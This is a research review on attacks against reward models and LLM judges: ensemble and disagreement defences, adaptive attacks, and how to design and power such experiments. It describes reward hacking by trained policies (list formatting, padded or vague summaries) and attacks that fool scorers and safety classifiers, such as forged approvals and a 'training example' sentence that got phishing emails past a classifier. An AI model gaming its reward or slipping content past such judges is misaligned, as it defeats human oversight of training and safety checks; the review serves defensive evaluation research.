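The defences that stopped many attacks also disrupted ordinary grading, and the others stopped almost none. Li and colleagues score each defence by averaging the attack success rate with the share of normal judging lost, so lower is better. Asking a language model to spot attacks scores best of the eight, at 30.3%, but by the same formula having no defence scores 29.9%. Results varied a lot between languages, and an operator who fears attacks more than false alarms would weight the two measures differently, but none of these defences is clearly worth using.

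### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores. If one model overrates a bad answer and the others don't, the average stays low. Averaging would block the typical Adv-RM attack. The earlier example scored 0.5 on the target and −3 on the second model, so its average is −1.25, well below an ordinary answer's score.

The benefit depends on how much of the error the models share. If the shared part of the error has variance v_shared and each model's own part has variance v_own, then for n models

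variance of the ensemble's error = v_shared + v_own / n

When shared and independent errors contribute equally to the variance, averaging five reward models reduces it by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for policies. A policy optimised against the average of n reward models approaches the best achievable quality if the models have no shared bias, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√n. If they share a bias, the policy approaches whatever the biased average favours.

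Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much it matters whether the reward models in an ensemble share pretraining. Their models are now old, but few later studies have varied this so carefully. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on human preferences. They could then build an ensemble from five models with separate pretraining or five that shared it. Each reward model can set its own zero point, which would have made a median or minimum across models meaningless, so they also trained the models to keep the scores of the two responses in each pair adding up to about zero.

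In best-of-n selection, summaries chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and to 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. When the researchers trained policies, reward hacking was rarest with the separately pretrained ensemble, but it still occurred. Evaluation with PaLM 2, an independent judge, showed more reward hacking than evaluation with the larger reward model, which had learned from the same preference data as the ensemble.

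Averaging the scores of five reward models couldn't prevent some exploits, because all five gave them higher scores. In policies trained to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%, from about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

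More recent results are similar. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on school maths problems against several evaluator models had a smoother reward curve than one trained against a single evaluator. But its accuracy still rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising.

### Does disagreement reveal a bad answer?

An ensemble can also treat disagreement as a warning and lower the reward accordingly:

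reward = average score − λ × standard deviation of the scores

This works only if disagreement goes with low quality, which in the experiment by Bukharin and colleagues was true of Adv-RM's answers (a correlation of −0.70) but not of ordinary ones (−0.05). Disagreement therefore accounted for about half the variation in quality among the attacks and almost none among ordinary answers. (The paper uses one symbol for both the plain gap between two scores and a weighted difference, so it is unclear which of them produced these figures.)

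A penalty on disagreement would thus add noise to most of a training run and become useful only once the policy started producing strange text. Bukharin and colleagues recommend using disagreement to find attack examples instead of as a constant penalty. The penalty can fail even on strange text. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensemble members tend to disagree about close calls but disagree too little about text far from the training data, where they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In their experiments, subtracting the standard deviation from the ensemble's average score usually did no better than using the average alone.

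### Attackers who know about the defence

Few of these defences have been tested against a truly adaptive attack. Tamber and colleagues ran each search on the defended model, and Bukharin and colleagues trained a new attacking policy in every round. Both tests are harder than replaying old attack text, but neither team redesigned its attack to get around the training.

Perplexity filters have failed against an attack redesigned to evade them. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) showed that repeating the planted text made it easier to predict than ordinary documents, so the filter let it through. That attack targeted a search system, but an attacker could do the same to a scorer. JudgeDeceiver already includes perplexity in the quantity it minimises.

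Training a policy on an ensemble's combined score acts as a natural adaptive attack on the ensemble, and it was enough to find the mistakes the members shared. Reward models with combined adversarial training did better when policies were trained on their scores. An LLM judge preferred the 8-billion-parameter policies trained on these models in about 46% of comparisons and those trained on the undefended model in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied.

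| Defence | Effect on ordinary text | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Combined adversarial training | Accuracy 63.3% → 62.9% at 3 billion parameters, 66.9% → 67.8% at 8 billion | About 36 GPU-hours to train the smaller model |
| Two rounds of Adv-RM | Accuracy 83.3% → 84.0% | 672 GPU-hours, against 224 for ordinary RLHF |
| Perplexity filter | Rejected 5% of clean answers in one study and 57–60% in another | Almost none if the system already computes token probabilities |
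| Ensemble of five | Better best-of-n results | About five times as much scoring, plus the cost of training five models |

The accuracy figures come from different benchmarks and the GPU-hours from different processors, so only the changes within a row are meaningful. Neither form of adversarial training reduced accuracy much.

Developers can reduce the compute an ensemble needs by having its members share a base model and differ only in their final layers, by training only a small add-on module for each member, or by averaging the members' weights into a single model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with add-on modules resisted reward hacking better than those with separate final layers. But all three designs normally start from one pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles were less effective when their members shared the same pretraining.

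Most of Adv-RM's extra compute goes to training the attacker, which takes 192 GPU-hours a round, compared with 32 for the new reward model. RRM, a method that needs much less compute, skips the attacker and adds training pairs in which the rejected answer belongs to a different prompt. Bukharin and colleagues found RRM a strong competitor, although policies trained with Adv-RM's reward models remained stable for longer.

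## What experiments would identify the conditions?

To learn why some attacks succeed, researchers need to change one condition at a time. The main studies differ in scorer, attack, budget, criterion and task all at once, so pooling their success rates can't show which difference mattered.

| Study | Scorers | Attack and budget | What counted as success | Why the text counted as bad | Test cases |
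|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | Three published reward models | Trained policy, 4 answers per prompt | Beating an ordinary answer | People or language models judged it worse | 128 prompts (50 samples for people) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two Skywork reward models | Policy writing gibberish, 8 answers per prompt | Beating GPT-5's answer | It was gibberish | 100 prompts |
| Tamber and colleagues | Their own reward models and Skywork's | Edits, up to 512 rounds of 256 candidates | Beating the chosen answer | Benchmark label from before the edits | 300 answers to 100 prompts |
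| Tiwari and colleagues | Three process reward models | Up to 100 optimised tokens | Rise in average reward | The solutions were flawed | 8 solutions |
| Raina and colleagues | FlanT5-xl as judge | Fixed phrase of up to four words | Rise in score or rank | The phrase added nothing | 80 articles, 48 dialogues |
| Zhao and colleagues | LLM judges | Ten fixed answers, no search | Judge accepts the answer | The answers were empty | Five sets of questions |

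Suppose one study finds that attack P fools scorer A 90% of the time, and another finds that attack Q fools scorer B 40% of the time. The 50-point gap could come entirely from the scorers or entirely from the attacks. It could also come from a larger difference between the scorers, partly offset by a difference between the attacks in the opposite direction. Running P on B would separate the two effects if they add, and running Q on A as well would show whether they do.

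The gold judgement has to stay the same too. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) re-scored stored chatbot replies to jailbreaks with four different judges. The success rates changed, but the main comparison went in the same direction with every judge. That is encouraging for comparisons within one study, but judges don't always give the same result. In the experiment by Bukharin and colleagues, Llama 405B's judgements showed a large difference in how easily two reward models were fooled, while human judgements showed little difference. Researchers therefore need to check the judge against people separately for each scorer.

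### Changing one property at a time

Researchers could run a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of settings. They could fine-tune LLM judges from one family of base models, varying their size, the amount of training data, the training goal (copying only verdicts, or the reasoning as well) and the scoring format. With two settings for each property, the experiment would need 2⁴ = 16 kinds of judge. Researchers couldn't test the effect of format on reward models that output one number. With process reward models, they could instead vary the rule for combining step scores, without retraining anything.

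Each kind of judge would need several training runs with different random seeds, or researchers could mistake one unusually robust run for an effect of size. Three runs each would make 48 judges. The researchers would then attack all of them with the same methods, such as a universal phrase, word edits, text tailored to each prompt and a trained policy.

Researchers don't need a separate search for each budget. If they run each search with the largest budget and record when it first succeeds, they can calculate the success rate at any smaller one. Even then, running one editing attack on 82 prompts per judge, with the budget Tamber and colleagues used, could take 516 million scores. Testing only a carefully chosen half of the 16 combinations would still separate the average effects of the four properties, provided that three-way interactions are negligible, but each two-way interaction would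 be confounded with another.

An attack's success is easiest to judge on tasks with known answers. If a maths solution has the wrong final answer and the attack cannot change that answer, the solution stays wrong however its score changes. For open-ended text, people would have to compare the original and attacked versions without knowing which was which.

Tamber and colleagues came closest to this design by varying only the method and strength of adversarial training. They measured the rank correlation between training strength and robustness, which is 1 if robustness always rises with strength and 0 if there is no trend. For reward models trained on gradient-guided swaps, the correlation was 0.91 against crude edits, 0.87 against gradient-guided swaps and 0.72 against swaps proposed by a language model. For models trained on paraphrases, it was at most 0.14 against each of these three attacks.

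A steady trend across several training strengths is better evidence of causation than a single comparison, which could reflect one lucky training run. But a rank correlation does not measure the size of the benefit, and the language model's swaps still usually succeeded even after the strongest training on gradient-guided swaps.

### When one condition changes another's effect

A scoring format might protect a judge from universal phrases but not from text tailored to one question. These invented success rates show why an average would be misleading:

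| Scoring format | Universal phrase | Tailored text |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scoring | 90% | 95% |
| Pairwise comparison | 10% | 90% |

Comparison lowers the success rate by 80 points for one attack and 5 for the other, an average of 42.5. The published results for universal phrases and JudgeDeceiver fit this pattern, but they came from different judges, and none of these studies measured all four cells for the same judge.

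In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on systems that decide whether to block harmful requests. The attack added a sentence that gave a teaching purpose and asked only for a general explanation, and the researchers tested these two parts separately and together. On LLM judges, asking for a general explanation had the full effect by itself. On the decision model Jev, the two parts interacted. Neither worked alone, but together they got some requests through. Testing only one part at a time on Jev would have suggested that neither mattered.

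### How many cases are enough?

Suppose an attack truly succeeds against one scorer 60% of the time and against another 80% of the time. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The approximate number of independent cases per scorer is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

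Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. With rates of 0.6 and 0.8, the formula gives (1.270 + 0.531)² / 0.04, or about 82 cases for each scorer.

Tiwari and colleagues used eight solutions in each part of their token experiment. With eight cases per scorer, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would detect a difference between attack success rates of 60% and 80% only about 5% of the time. If an attack fooled one scorer on all eight cases, the difference would be statistically significant only if it fooled the other on three or fewer.

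That comparison is a little unfair because Tiwari and colleagues measured average rewards, which carry more information than counts of successes. Eight solutions were enough to detect the huge effect on Skywork-1.5B. On Skywork-7B, one token lowered the average reward on new problems by 0.059 and 50 tokens raised it by 0.070, but eight solutions are too few to interpret these changes.

Extra answers to the same prompt add less information than extra prompts. If a study has N answers, with m to each prompt, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same prompt, then

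effective number of cases = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In Zhang and colleagues' shuffled attack on the Qwen reward model, six prompts accounted for most of the failures, and the correlation between results for the same prompt was at least 0.83. The 800 answers therefore gave no more information than about 120 independent ones would have.

Testing both scorers on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, unless their outcomes are unrelated. About 37 prompts are enough if the attack fools the weaker scorer on every prompt where it fools the stronger one. Detecting an interaction between attack and format takes more data. If one attack succeeds 60% of the time in one format and 80% in the other, while a second attack succeeds 80% of the time in both, detecting the interaction takes about 140 cases for each of the four combinations of attack and format.

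Comparing one small preference model with one large one on 1,000 prompts would show precisely how much those two models differ, but not whether size caused the difference. Identifying the cause requires additional training runs, however many prompts are used.

### Comparisons that hold the attack fixed

Li, Huang and colleagues sent the same attacks to Jev, five LLM judges and, where the task allowed, dedicated safety classifiers. Most tests used 100 cases per condition. The systems judged whether inputs were harmful or deceptive, not which answer people would prefer, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference models.

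The task changed which attacks worked. Text forged to look like an earlier approval never got a harmful request past Jev, but similar forgeries made it pass 19% to 29% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged. A sentence calling the email a training example had no effect on Jev but made the classifier Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously caught. A single robustness score for each system would hide these differences.

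The study also shows how easily a comparison can go wrong. Missing translations made Jev look much harder to fool than the LLM judges in an early test of translated requests. The translation model had silently refused 43% of the requests, and the gap disappeared once the researchers had translated them all. Another test was meant to compare cases near Jev's decision threshold with cases far from it, but the researchers found that the supposedly near group was farther away.

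When the researchers sent unchanged inputs again, LLM judges changed their decisions between 1.5% and 8.6% of the time, depending on the judge and task, so a 5% attack success rate may reflect only ordinary inconsistency. For phishing, the attack success rate for each system covered only the emails that system had flagged before the attack, 62 for Jev and 81 for one LLM judge. Comparing the systems on emails that all of them had flagged would remove this difference. The systems also differ in size, training and design, so even a perfect comparison wouldn't show why one resisted attacks better.

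Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, compared models on shared questions, including three sizes from one family. Their attack added comments that argued for a wrong answer without stating new facts, and it searched for effective comments separately for each model. It reversed 50 of 81 correct decisions by the 0.8-billion-parameter model, 43 of 89 at 4 billion and 42 of 89 at 9 billion. The researchers conclude that robustness improved between the first two sizes, but by a simple test, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, and the sets of questions were not identical.

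Changing the success criterion also reversed the ranking of two attacks on Jev. An earlier attack, JevOut, changed 56.6% of Jev's correct decisions, compared with 34.7% for the new attack. After an independent model discarded successes that relied on new facts or broke other rules, JevOut's rate fell to 10.9% and the new attack's to 30.1%. The stricter criterion favours the new attack, which followed those rules from the start, but it addresses a real problem, since new facts can make a changed decision correct.

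### Testing defences against an informed attacker

Research on image classifiers offers standards for testing a defence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends designing an adaptive attack after fixing every detail of the defence, and designing a new attack if the defence later changes.

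Even an adaptive test can be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated or substantially weakened all 13 published defences they studied, although nearly all of the original papers had tried adaptive attacks. The successful attacks were often simpler than those in the original papers, but each had to be tailored to the defence. The researchers concluded that no automatic procedure could replace this tailoring.

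Several of the recommended checks carry over to scorers:

- Doubling the length of a search shouldn't noticeably raise its success rate. If it does, the original search was too short to measure robustness.
- Giving an attacker more freedom shouldn't make the attack worse, as it did in the token search against Qwen-7B.
- An attack should work on the same scorer with the defence removed. Otherwise, its failure may reflect a weak attack.
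- A scorer should face attacks that it didn't encounter in training. Bukharin and colleagues retested their retrained reward models only with Adv-RM.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting success separately for each prompt. If two attacks each fool a scorer on half the prompts, an attacker who can try both might succeed on anywhere from 50% to 100% of them, and the average of the two rates wouldn't show where in that range the attacker falls.

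Other checks need adapting for text. Attacks on images usually make only small changes, so the correct label stays the same. An attacker who can rewrite a text without limit could produce a good answer, so a 100% success rate means little without a gold judgement of the answer's quality. Carlini and colleagues expect attacks with access to gradients to beat those without, and treat the opposite result as a warning sign. That sign is weaker for text, because a gradient only roughly predicts the effect of replacing a whole token.

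Wang and colleagues tested four defences that changed Jev's instructions or marked the outside comments. These blocked 41% to 57% of old attacks. When the researchers reran the search against each defence so that attacks could adapt to it, the number of successes fell by only 24% to 38%. Testing the defences only on old attacks would therefore have overstated their value.

### Predicting success on a new scorer

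A useful theory would predict whether an attack will work before anyone tries it. Tiwari and colleagues' measure of the high-reward region around the optimised tokens requires running the attack first, so it could at best predict whether the attack will transfer to other problems. Its rank correlation with the rise in reward on new problems is 0.94 across the six combinations of model and token count for the two Skywork models, but falls to 0.12 when the three combinations for Qwen-7B are added.

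To test fairly whether a measure predicts attack success, researchers would choose it using some families of preference models, record predictions for another family, and only then attack that family. Possible measures include accuracy on ordinary answers, stability under rewording, and disagreement between training runs. Earlier results cast doubt on each of these, but a combination might still predict attack success better than the developer's name or the model's size.

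A certified guarantee would go further by proving that no permitted change to a text can raise its score by more than a stated amount. If very few changes are permitted, a computer could check every version of the text. An answer with ten replaceable words and five synonyms for each has about 60 million (6¹⁰) versions. With 20 replaceable words, it has about 3.7 million billion, which is too many to check, so a proof would need mathematical bounds on the scorer's behaviour.

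Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs usually cover only particular examples and small changes. A certificate for synonym swaps wouldn't rule out a successful attack that inserts a sentence or uses a new answer from a trained policy. None of the studies in the table above provides such a certificate for its scorers.

Wang and colleagues offer a different guarantee. Their defence runs the model again without the outside comments and uses that decision. The comments then cannot affect the decision, provided the software labels their source correctly and the model gives the same answer to the same input. This could protect a judge from comments attached to a case, but it cannot protect a preference model when the attacker writes the answer being scored, because removing that text would leave nothing to score.
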